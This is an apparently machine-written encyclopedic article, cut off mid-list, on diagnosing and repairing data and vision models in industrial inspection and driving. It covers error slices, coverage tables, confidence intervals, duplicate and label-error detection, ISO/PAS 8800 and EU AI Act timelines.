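# Automatic diagnosis and repair of data and models in industrial computer vision

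## What automatic diagnosis is and why average accuracy is not enough

Automatic diagnosis and repair of data and models is a branch of machine-learning engineering that uses software to find the kinds of image on which an image-recognition model fails, trace those failures to a cause and remove that cause. *Vision Model Diagnosis* (Luo, 2023) defines diagnosis as the systematic analysis and evaluation of vision models to understand their behaviour and fix their shortcomings. The supplier LatticeFlow similarly offers "automatic diagnosis and improvement of data and models", according to the speaker's biography in *Model Blind Spot Discovery for Better Models* (Bielik and Garnitz, 2023).

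To train a vision model, engineers collect thousands of images and label each one with the correct answer. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output mostly agrees with the labels. Because nobody writes rules for what a scratch or a pedestrian looks like, engineers can't find the model's mistakes by reading the code. They have to infer its weaknesses from its output.

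### Three uses and the cost of a wrong answer

Surface inspection is the classic factory use of computer vision. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026), from Bosch in India, describes a station that checks fuel injector needles. The station turns each needle through a full circle in 18 steps, and two cameras photograph it at every step, for 36 images per part. If the system misses a flaw, a defective part can leave the factory, and if it raises a false alarm, the factory rejects a usable one. Because of these two risks, *Flow Mismatching* (2026), a paper on detecting defects without labelled examples, cautions that accuracy on a public benchmark does not show that a method suits a production line.

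In driving, a missed pedestrian can mean a death, and a false alarm causes needless braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, although most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. In the IIHS tests reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda in 88%. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, as road workers do. A Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS tested complete braking systems and could not say why two of them failed, so the results do not show whether the vision models were at fault. The motoring association AAA found that the rate of avoided night-time collisions rose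 from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to the AASHTO Journal's article *AAA*, but high-visibility clothing still prevented some of the four tested cars from detecting the pedestrian at all.

Workplace safety systems can use a site's existing cameras to monitor people. *Event Recognition for Improved Safety Management*, a case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), covers software that does this and logs missing high-visibility vests, speeding vehicles and people in prohibited areas. Mistakes matter most in jobs such as work on energised power lines. *MRC-DETR*, a paper on detecting protective equipment, cites American figures showing that accidents in such work involved 1,399 workers from 2010 to 2022, of whom 582 died. If a model mistakes a bare hand for an insulated glove, the worker remains at risk. False alarms also matter because these systems run all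 day. *Human Pose Estimation for Real-World Deployment* treats both kinds of mistake as operational and safety problems, and EU-OSHA adds that a constant stream of data can overload and tire the staff who monitor it.

### Data, tasks and scores

Engineers usually divide their labelled images into three parts. They train the model on the training images, and use the validation images to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. If they pick the version with the best validation score, that score tends to be too high, so they keep the test images aside until the end. Krishnaraj and Chopade divided 2,621 images of the needle's seat, the region that contains its sealing line, into 2,099 for training, 261 for validation and 261 for testing. They scored the model on the validation images after each pass through the training images, and stopped once ten passes had brought no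 improvement.

The split between training and test data can be flawed without anyone noticing. *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018), a checklist from the Stanford DAWN research project, gives the example of several records from one patient. If some fall into the training set and others into the test set, the model can score well by memorising the patient. The same problem arises when photographs of one machine part end up in both sets. For diagnosis and repair, engineers need a stricter safeguard, a locked test set of labelled images. They keep these images out of both activities and use them only to judge the result.

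Three tasks cover most industrial uses. In classification, the model gives one answer for the whole image, such as whether a needle's shaft is bent. In detection, it draws a box around each object, such as each helmet in a drone photograph, and names the object's class. In segmentation, it marks the exact outline of an object, such as a scratch. The labels take the same form as the model's output for each task.

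Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective, and recall is the share of defective items that are flagged. Suppose 10 of 100 castings have cracks, and a model flags 12 castings, 8 of which are cracked. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Flagging more castings can raise recall but usually lowers precision.

Scoring predicted boxes requires a rule for what counts as a hit. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Many evaluations count a box as a hit if its IoU is at least 0.5. If the correct box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 2 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. For boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, the same 2-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.96. A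 small placement error therefore lowers the IoU much more for small objects than for large ones.

Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes a detector's results in one number. The detector gives each box a confidence value. For one class, the evaluation program goes through the boxes from the most to the least confident, records the precision each time it reaches another true object, and averages these values, counting zero for every object the detector never found. Suppose an image contains two helmets and the detector returns three boxes, of which the first and third are right. Precision is 1 at the first helmet and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. The mAP is the mean over all classes, so if the average precision for gloves is 0.43, the mAP for helmets and gloves is 0.63. mAP50 accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP50-95 is averaged over ten thresholds from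 0.5 to 0.95, so it is higher when boxes are placed more exactly.

### How an average conceals a weak spot

Consider a model that is right on 97% of 10,000 test images and wrong on the other 300. Only 200 of the 10,000 images, or 2%, were taken at night, but they account for 80 of the errors. The model's error rate is therefore 40% on the night images and about 2.2% on the other 9,800, roughly an 18-fold difference.

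Poor performance on night images barely lowers the average. If engineers brought the night images up to the standard of the rest, overall accuracy would rise only from 97% to just under 98%. Relying on the average can even lead engineers to choose the wrong model. Suppose a new version makes 100 fewer errors by day and 40 more at night. Its accuracy rises to 97.6%, but it now fails on 60% of night images. The 97% figure also holds only for a test set with 2% night images. A camera that runs around the clock in winter may take half its pictures in the dark, and there the original model would be right about 79% of the time. This kind of difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use is called a distribution shift.

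Night images form a slice, a group of images or objects that share a describable property. When a model fails on a slice clearly more often than on average, engineers call it an error slice. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) gives the example of a car classifier that does well in general but poorly on vintage cars. *GH-ESD* (2025) documents such systematic failures in several modern detectors and a segmentation model. The literature review in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) reports that detectors of protective equipment on building sites consistently lose accuracy in changing light, when the view is obstructed and when workers stand close together.

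In *UAV-Based Safety-Oriented Object Detection for Live-Line Operations*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on drone pictures of work on power lines. It reached an mAP50 of 0.949 and an mAP50-95, the stricter measure, of 0.635. Telegraph poles had an mAP50-95 of 0.795 and cross arms 0.760, while helmets scored 0.550 and insulated gloves 0.430. The large, rigid structures raise the average, while the two items that protect the worker score lowest. Tang and colleagues conclude that an aggregate mAP is not sufficient for a safety application. Their figures may be somewhat generous, because they had no separate test set and scored the final detector on the validation images they had used to compare designs.

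Alavian, Cui and Wang (2022), engineers at Toyota's software company Woven, came to a similar view in *Improving Machine Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicles*. They accept average scores for comparing model designs in research, where a loss on individual images matters little, but found them inadequate for a car. When they filtered their results for missed pedestrians and sorted them by box size, the misses were worse among small boxes.

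### Where the fault can lie

A poor score on night images is a symptom, and several quite different faults can produce it.

Labels on industrial images may be wrong because of carelessness or poor resolution. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) sets a bound on the share of wrong labels beyond which automated quality control becomes less effective. Labels can also harm a model when each one is defensible but they are inconsistent. Andrew Ng, founder of the inspection-software company Landing AI, described an example from a steel plant in a talk published as *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021). The plant's model recognised 39 types of defect with 76% accuracy, and months of work on the model did not improve that figure. An engineer from Landing AI then noticed that two people drew boxes around specks of lubricant differently. Within about two weeks of work on the data,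 accuracy passed 90%. Ng's company sells tools for this kind of work, and he did not explain how the plant measured accuracy. Only about 30 of some 10,000 images showed this defect, so other corrections probably contributed much of the gain.

The training data may lack coverage, for example by containing hardly any night scenes. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) interviewed engineers for *HiBug2* and sorted common errors into two groups. Some errors come from the distribution of the data, such as rare cases or misleading correlations, and others from the difficulty of the task, such as objects that are hidden, tiny or blurred. More examples can help with rare cases, but a glove that covers four pixels may remain impossible to recognize however many gloves the training set contains, and then the site needs a better camera. A misleading correlation can lead the model to learn a shortcut, which is a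 cue, such as the background, that predicts the label in the training data but not in use.

Training itself may have failed, for instance because the program changed the weights in steps of the wrong size. *When a model fails, what is the error* (2022) describes DeepDiagnosis, a tool that monitors training for eight kinds of error condition. Two models that fail for different reasons can have the same low score, so the score alone gives an engineer little guidance on what to change.

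Finally, the fault may be in the system around the model. At Bosch, the simplest system rejected a needle if the models detected any defect in any image. It caught all 104 faulty needles in the trial but also rejected 159 of 276 good ones, or 57.6%. Krishnaraj and Chopade then added ten rules taken from the plant's existing quality standards. One ignores marks of up to 8 by 8 pixels, and another accepts grinding marks of up to 40 by 30 pixels in the lower two-thirds of the seat region. With no change to the models, false rejects fell to 30 needles, or 10.9%, and the system still caught all 104 faulty ones. The segmentation model had a recall of only 37% for individual defects in single images, but the system can reject a faulty needle by detecting one disqualifying defect in one of many images. Catching all 104 faulty needles is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

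In March 2026 the American road-safety regulator NHTSA extended its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software FSD after identifying nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a safeguard around the vision model, software that should detect when glare or airborne matter has degraded the camera image and warn the driver in time.

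### The order of work and where it came from

The work follows a rough order, which the night images can illustrate. The team first lists the conditions the system must handle, including darkness. Engineers call this written list the operational design domain. The team then audits the data by counting the night images and checking their labels, and audits the model by measuring errors on night images and other slices. Next it traces the cause, which may be too few night images, bad labels, a training fault or a badly set camera. It chooses a repair only after this step. A repair is any change to data, weights or deployment that should remove the weakness. The team then verifies on the locked test set that night errors have fallen and daytime results have not got worse. After release it monitors the system, because new conditions will turn up. In practice teams repeat this loop many times.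 MIT's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, a course lecture, recommends a shorter version in which students clean the data, train a first model, use that model to improve the data, and only then try other model designs. It warns them against skipping the third step.

Automatic diagnosis draws on three lines of work. Software testing contributed the habit of looking for faults methodically before release; Stanford DAWN argued in 2018 that engineers should debug data as they debug code, because data now determine what a program does. Database research contributed data-cleaning tools, which find and correct corrupted entries in tables. The third source is the "data-centric AI" movement, which Ng began to promote publicly in March 2021. Its advocates hold the model fixed and systematically improve the data, whereas researchers had mostly held the data fixed and improved the model. Ng's practical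 reason, he told MIT Sloan, was that every factory makes something different and may need its own model. A factory may have only 50 or 100 pictures of a defect, too few for inconsistent labels to average out.

### What software does and what people decide

Today's tools flag labels that look wrong, rank slices by error rate and propose images to add to the training set. The system of Chen and colleagues goes further than most. It describes each image with tags such as lighting or background, searches combinations of tags for error slices, and picks new images for retraining that resemble those in the worst slices.

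People still supply much of the interpretation. At Woven, the software sorted all of a driving model's results in under a minute, listing the scenes with the most front collisions first. The engineers saw that many of these scenes included a vehicle ahead. They guessed that the training data had too few examples of stopping behind another vehicle, and selected more. Alavian and colleagues report that front collisions in the evaluation then fell to about a third of their earlier level.

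People also set the standards that the software measures against. When two labellers disagree about scratched pills, a tool can show the disagreement, but someone at the plant has to decide how long a scratch must be to make a pill defective. Someone also has to decide how to balance missed defects against false rejects. Krishnaraj and Chopade put the detection of faulty needles first and counted a drop in false rejects as progress only if the system still caught the faulty ones.

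## Stating what the system must handle and checking that the data cover it

The first step is to define the operational design domain (ODD), the list of conditions the system must handle. Carmakers use the term for roads, weather and traffic, while in a factory the list covers lamps, lenses and product variants. Without this list, nobody can tell whether a dataset has gaps, because a gap is a condition that the system will encounter but the data don't include.

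### From a list of conditions to a table

For example, a camera above a conveyor might take one picture of each machined aluminium housing, which a model then classifies as cracked or sound. The line makes 10,000 housings a day, about 100 of them cracked. A requirement such as "must work in normal factory conditions" does not specify anything an engineer can count. The team therefore splits the conditions into factors, gives each factor a few values, and writes down how often the model may miss a crack under each value.

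| Factor | Values | Tolerated share of missed cracks |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | normal, dim, glare | 1%, 1%, 5% |
| Part of the surface hidden | none, up to 10%, 10–50% | 1%, 1%, 5% |
| Camera | original, replacement, original with dusty lens | 1%, 1%, 5% |
| Product variant | A, B, C | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Surface | dry, oily, dusty | 1%, 1%, 5% |

These rates have to be based on what the plant can tolerate, regardless of what the model achieves. If there are 100 cracked housings a day and the customer accepts two, the overall miss rate can be at most 2%. If glare affects 5% of housings, a miss rate of 5% under glare and 1% elsewhere gives 1.2% overall, which is below the limit. A complete table would also have a column of limits for false rejects.

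*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, goes through the same derivation for a car that must recognise stop signs. It starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then accounts for the car's braking distance and the fact that each sign appears in many camera frames. The result is a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and cap position error at 1.2 metres.

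Hawkins then combines all three into a single threshold, an mAP of at least 0.90, and requires the detector to reach it across the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Applying the threshold across conditions guards against a good overall average hiding poor results in some of them. But mAP still mixes misses with false alarms, and Hawkins notes that engineers must show that meeting the threshold satisfies the original requirements. For the housings, it is simpler to keep the miss rate and the false-reject rate separate, since the two kinds of error affect the plant differently.

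The table must also define which images fall outside the domain. For example, if a gripper hides more than half of a housing, the image is outside the domain, and the station should send the part to a person. In the stop-sign example, a step before the detector can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, or that show signs of sensor damage, and trigger a safe state in the vehicle. This filter lets engineers make firmer assumptions about the images that reach the model. The specification must also state technical properties of the images, such as size and resolution, because a new camera can change these even when the scene stays the same.

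### Counting combinations

A dataset may contain many images with glare and many of oily housings but none of an oily housing under glare. Checking each factor separately would not reveal this. Five factors with three values each give 243 combinations, and many will be so rare that the plant could wait years for an example.

Software testers often check only that every pair of values occurs, not every full combination. Five factors with three values each form ten pairs of factors, and each of these has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, for a total of 90. Pairwise coverage is the share of these 90 that occur in the dataset, or occur at least some minimum number of times. One picture covers ten pairs, so about a dozen well-chosen pictures could cover all 90. If the replacement camera has never been used, the 12 pairs that include it are missing and coverage is at most 78 out of 90, or 87%. The list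 of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage because it shows which pictures the team needs to take.

Pairwise coverage assumes that most failures depend on one or two conditions at a time. A dataset can contain all 90 pairs and still lack an image of an oily housing of variant C under glare. To cover such cases, Hawkins asks domain experts for combinations that are hard for human drivers or gave earlier systems trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and adds images of them to the verification data. The team could choose a few triples for the housings in the same way.

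The stop-sign example has a more demanding rule for the data as a whole, which must include samples for "each viable combination" of the listed features. Three of the six features have four values and three have three, which gives 1,728 combinations but only 183 pairs of values from different features. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, but covering every combination for every class would take more than 74,000. The team can exclude combinations that aren't viable, such as heavy rain with strong glare, which seldom occur together, but it has to record which ones it excluded and why. Otherwise it could raise coverage by declaring the missing cases impossible. The analysis Hawkins describes found too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones.

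### Supplying the missing descriptions

To count combinations, engineers need to know the lighting, surface and other factors for every picture. Some of these are already in the plant's records, where the order number gives the product variant and the serial number identifies the camera. Others, such as glare and oil, are visible only in the picture, and tagging a large collection by hand is often too slow and expensive.

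*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) obtains the tags from CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a sentence that match have embeddings that are close together. For the housings, an engineer would write one short description per value, such as "a dry metal part", "an oily metal part" and "a dusty metal part". The program then assigns each picture the value whose description has the embedding closest to the picture's. If a picture contains several objects, as in pedestrian detection, it does this for each object separately. The output is a table with one row per picture or object and one column per factor.

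A vision-language model (VLM), which can answer questions about an image, can also tag the pictures. The engineer asks it the same question about every picture and allows only the values in the table as answers. Gannamaneni and colleagues chose CLIP partly because it needs less computing power than the GPT-based tagging in an earlier tool. If neither kind of model can tag a subject well, as may happen with unusual metal finishes, people can tag a few hundred pictures and a program can give each remaining picture the tag of its nearest tagged neighbours. Automatic tags contain errors, so the team should check a sample of pictures for each value by hand before relying on the counts.

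The same embeddings help fill gaps in the data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses metadata, map data and image-text embeddings to search driving recordings for files that meet a data requirement. A plant that stores all its pictures could search them for "oily part with strong reflection" before staging new ones.

### How many pictures a claim needs

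One picture that covers a pair shows only that the condition is present in the data. Measuring an error rate takes far more pictures. If the model misses the crack in 8 of 100 pictures of cracked housings under glare, the measured miss rate is 8%, but another 100 pictures would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

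The Wilson interval suits small samples and low error rates. If p is the measured rate and n the number of pictures, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.08 and n = 100, the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. The limit for glare in the table is 5%, so these 100 pictures do not settle whether the model breaks it. If the model missed 80 cracks in 1,000 pictures, the interval would be 6.5% to 9.8% and the answer would be clear.

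A simpler textbook formula leaves out the terms with z² and fails when there are no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero width, as if the model were perfect. An error-free test should be read as setting an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce no errors at least 5% of the time. For 300 pictures the bound is about 1%, since 0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of pictures, so a limit of 5% takes about 60 error-free pictures and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000. If the model makes one miss, supporting a 1% limit takes about 475 pictures. The upper end of the Wilson interval for no errors in 300 is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.

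Only cracked housings count towards the miss rate, and only sound ones count towards the false-reject rate. A random sample of 10,000 housings contains about 100 with cracks. If a fifth of the sample goes into the test set, the test set has about 20 cracked housings. Even if the system catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be 14%. Glare affects five cracked housings a day. Because the limit for glare is looser, the test needs only 60 of these housings, which take about 12 days to collect, rather than 300, which would take 60 days.

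Collecting 300 cracked housings for each of the 243 full combinations would take 72,900. If the values were evenly spread, 2,700 would provide 300 for each pair of values, because any given pair would occur in one picture out of nine. Real production is never that even, so the team has to stage some of the rare conditions. The team should also expect some false alarms, because among 90 intervals with 95% confidence, four or five will miss the true rate by chance.

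All these figures assume independent cases. Ten pictures of the same cracked housing are closer to one case than to ten. For the same reason, the sample size at the Bosch station is the number of needles, not the number of pictures. The station falsely rejected 30 of 276 good needles, which gives a fairly wide Wilson interval of 7.7% to 15.1% for the false reject rate.

### Near-duplicates and leakage

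Near-duplicates are pictures that show the same object in almost the same way, such as two exposures taken a second apart. They mostly waste space in a training set, but in a test set they give some housings more weight than others and make the sample look larger than it is. The worst case is leakage, the flawed split described earlier, in which one picture of a housing is in the training set and another is in the test set.

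Abbaspour and colleagues give two typical causes in driving data: developers split consecutive video frames between training and test sets, or they take both sets from the same streets in the same weather. They also review a study of the public driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which vehicles visited the same places in the training and test portions. When the researchers separated the portions by location, the measured performance of map-building methods fell significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which design worked best no longer held. For the housings, this means splitting by serial number or, better, by production batch, since housings from one batch can share tool marks. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images of each sign class for internal testing, which keeps the classes in proportion but does not guarantee that all the frames of one sign end up in the same set.

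Splitting by batch works only if the records are right, so a search for similar pictures is a useful second check. The older technique is perceptual hashing, which reduces each picture to a short code for its coarse pattern of light and dark and compares the codes. Newer tools compare embeddings. *SelfClean*, the method that Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, introduced, works as follows:

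1. It trains an encoder on the dataset itself without using the labels. One variant, DINO, teaches the encoder to give similar output for different crops and alterations of the same picture.
2. The encoder turns every picture into an embedding.
3. For each pair of pictures the program computes the cosine similarity s, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, and converts it into a distance, (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.01.
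4. It sorts the pairs by distance, closest first, and a person examines the list from the top.

A large dataset has too many pairs of pictures for people to check them all for duplicates, but they can check each picture against its nearest neighbour. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, which form 137 million pairs. After each round of checking, the program searched for another neighbour of each picture with a confirmed duplicate, until a round produced no duplicates. This took ten rounds. The procedure needs at most two judgements per picture and finds every group of duplicates, provided that each true duplicate is closer than any picture that isn't one.

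That condition is doubtful for an inspection camera. Pictures of thousands of defect-free housings of variant A, all taken from the same angle against the same belt, may be closer to each other than two pictures of one housing in different light. A distance threshold that works for holiday photographs could mark most of the dataset as duplicates, so the team has to set the threshold using its own pictures. It can draw 50 pairs from each of several distance bands, use serial numbers to check which pairs show the same housing, and put the threshold where the share of true duplicates falls below an acceptable level. To estimate how many duplicates the threshold misses, it can add slightly rotated or brightened copies of known pictures and count how many the search finds.

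*SelfClean* also has an automatic mode, which models how the scores of clean data should be distributed and flags those that are improbably low. It still needs a significance level and a rough guess of the share of bad data. When a person reviews the data instead, Gröger and colleagues estimate that ranking cuts the inspection effort by a factor of 5 to 50, depending on the type of problem and the method it replaces.

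The *SelfClean* experiments added altered copies of images to clean datasets and tested whether each method ranked the copies first. One measure was the chance that a true duplicate pair ranks above a pair that isn't a duplicate, for which random guessing gives 50%. On everyday photographs with rotated, flipped, resized or blurred copies, *SelfClean* with DINO scored 100.0% after rounding, compared with 57.8% for perceptual hashing and 62.5% for SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Its average precision, which is higher when true duplicates are concentrated at the top of the ranking, was 43.7%, while both older methods scored 0.2% or less.

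The result was much weaker on X-ray images, where the average precision was only 0.4%, although the ranking measure was still 98.5%. Both figures are possible because there are so many pairs. If 1.5% of 50 million other pairs rank above a typical duplicate, a person has to look through 750,000 pairs before reaching it. When the added copies of X-rays carried watermarks, rulers and similar artefacts, SSIM and perceptual hashing had a higher average precision than *SelfClean*. X-rays of the same body part look much alike, as do pictures of the same housing, so results in a plant will probably be closer to these than to those on everyday photographs.

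*CleanPatrick* tests such methods on naturally occurring problems. Gröger and colleagues collected 496,377 judgements from 933 people with medical knowledge and found that 21% of the photographs had near-duplicates, 4% did not belong in the collection, and many had wrong labels. People recognised duplicates easily, but existing methods had more trouble, especially when one picture showed only part of another. The benchmark could favour methods like the team's own *SelfClean*, because they used DINO embeddings to choose the pairs that people judged. To check for this, they examined a sample of pairs proposed by perceptual hashing and SSIM and found no further duplicates. They used a Wilson interval to estimate that they might have missed at most 2.5%, which is the bound the formula gives for about 150 pairs with no duplicates among them.

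Neither study provides comparable duplicate-detection results for CleanVision or fastdup, two tools that Gröger and colleagues list among existing data-cleaning software. A plant that uses either tool should run the test with planted copies before trusting a report that finds no duplicates. If the tool finds a leak between the training and test sets, the plant should remove the training copy so that the test set stays the same and scores remain comparable.

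### Corrupted files, outliers and class imbalance

Corrupted files are the easiest problem to find. A program opens every file, records those it cannot read, and compares each image's size with the specification. Gröger and colleagues note that simple rules can also catch images with unusual brightness, aspect ratio, resolution, sharpness or entropy. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are, and a value near zero suggests a blank image. For the housings, the team can take the normal range of each value from a week of good production and inspect any images that fall outside it.

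Outliers are pictures unlike the rest, such as an empty belt or a mechanic's hand. *SelfClean* finds them by clustering. Each picture starts as its own group, and the program keeps merging the two closest groups. Pictures that join a larger group late are probably outliers. On everyday photographs with some X-rays mixed in, this method ranked an X-ray as more of an outlier than a photograph 98.4% of the time. Two older outlier detectors, HBOS and ECOD, did so 67% and 68% of the time. With heavily blurred copies of the photographs, the two older detectors scored only around 2%, which means that they almost always rated a blurred picture as more ordinary than a sharp one. Because blur is common on factory cameras, a separate sharpness check is worth having whatever outlier detector the team uses. On *CleanPatrick*, however, Gröger and colleagues found classical detectors competitive at finding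 off-topic pictures when people had time to review only a few.

No program should delete outliers automatically. Gröger and colleagues distinguish pictures that got into the dataset by mistake from rare ones that belong there, and the same search finds both. In inspection, an outlier may show the kind of crack that the plant most needs to keep examples of.

Counting the examples in each class is enough to detect imbalance, but how to handle it depends on what the data are for. In the stop-sign example, developers merged rare warning signs for particular wild animals into one class and used fewer of the plentiful speed-limit signs, so that training did not neglect the rare classes. Hawkins advises against balancing the verification data in the same way. For the housings, a training set with equal numbers of cracked and sound parts can be sensible. A test set with that mix can still give the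 miss rate and the false-reject rate, but the precision measured on it would be much too high, because only one housing in a hundred on the production line has a crack.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

For carmakers, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) turns many of these checks into formal requirements. It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO published it in December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision. It does not apply to a housing inspection line, but a plant can still use its method.

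According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification names nine dataset properties that matter for safety: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness means that the data cover the defined input space, including safety-critical scenarios, so a dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the car must drive at night. Independence means that there is no leakage. Most of the other properties concern individual records or how data are handled, but *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that representativeness concerns how well the distribution of the whole dataset matches real conditions. A dataset can cover all 90 pairs and still be unrepresentative, for example if half the housings in it are oily but only a tenth of those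 on the line are.

The developer must define a life cycle for each dataset, from requirements through collection to maintenance. During that life cycle, the developer must analyse how shortcomings in the data could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, find the root causes of those shortcomings and specify countermeasures. The developer must also be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement of the AI system. For the housings, "at least 60 cracked parts under glare" would trace back to the 5% limit, and that limit would trace back to the two cracked parts a day that the customer accepts.

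Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm give examples of such requirements. One requires at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated, so a set of 11,000 with 9,500 annotated fails. Another requires at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. Rules like these can easily be checked automatically, but they are weak on their own because 2,200 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second cover only 73 seconds of driving. The specification separates verification, which confirms that the dataset meets its written requirements, from validation, which confirms that it is fit for its intended use. The 73-second recording would pass verification but fail validation.

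### What the EU AI Act asks, and from when

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the EU AI Act with this year's changes. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must reflect the specific setting where the system will work, and the provider must identify gaps that prevent compliance and plan how to close them. A table of factors with coverage counts would be natural evidence for this.

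Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself and its surroundings, and the article lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Neither article gives a number, but Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. The last column of the housings table is for these metrics and thresholds.

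None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A workplace camera could fall into this group if the employer uses it to evaluate workers.
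- 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment.

The rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a far-reaching repair could bring an old system within the Act. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

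Many inspection cameras will stay outside it. Under the amended Article 6, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, such as a camera that looks for cosmetic scratches, is not a safety component. The article's next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the status of a camera that looks for cracks in a high-pressure housing is less clear.

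Under the amendments, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, including safety components such as a camera that stops a press when a hand comes too close. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Sector laws already governed road vehicles. Articles 10 and 15 therefore indicate to carmakers, and now to machine builders, what their sector rules will contain.

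### Conditions nobody listed

Suppose the plant changes its coolant and the new one leaves a bluish film on the housings. The table has no row for film colour, so the checks miss the change. Pairwise coverage stays at 100% because it counts only combinations of values listed in the table. The search for duplicates and corrupted files finds nothing, and the intervals remain as narrow as before, although they describe housings without the film. The automatic tagging of Gannamaneni and colleagues has the same limit, because it describes pictures only along dimensions that someone has defined in advance.

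Teams can extend the list systematically. One method that Abbaspour and colleagues recommend is HAZOP, a hazard study from industrial safety engineering in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each item. For the housings, applying "wrong" to the surface might lead someone to ask about a different coolant. HAZOP takes a lot of work and depends on the experts' knowledge. Another method is error guessing, in which engineers draw on faults they have seen before, such as a driving system that mistakes shadows for obstacles. The outlier search can also reveal a missing condition by finding a group of pictures that no row of the table describes, but only after that condition has appeared in the data.

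Hawkins therefore treats the ODD as a document that grows during development, as tests and safety analyses reveal which features of the surroundings affect the model. These methods can add rows to the table but cannot show that it is complete.

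## Finding wrong and missing labels

A dataset can cover every listed condition and still have wrong labels. Suppose someone has labeled a cracked housing as sound. In the training set, this picture trains the model to ignore the crack, and in the test set, it counts as a false reject when a model finds the crack. Checking every label by hand is slow, so most tools compare the labels with a model's predictions and send the most suspicious disagreements to a person. But the model makes mistakes too, so a disagreement alone does not show whether the label or the prediction is wrong.

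### Confident learning

For images with one label each, a widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed and released as the open-source package cleanlab. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier. Take a plant that has labelled 900 metal parts as clean and 100 as scratched:

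1. **Out-of-sample predictions.** The program divides the pictures into, say, five groups. It trains five models, each on four of the groups, and uses each model to predict the group left out. A model that trained on a mislabelled picture might have memorised the wrong label and would then agree with it. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, so all pictures of one part belong in one group.
2. **A threshold for each class.** The program takes all parts labelled scratched and averages the probability of "scratched" that the models gave them. Suppose this average is 0.80, and the matching average for clean parts is 0.90.
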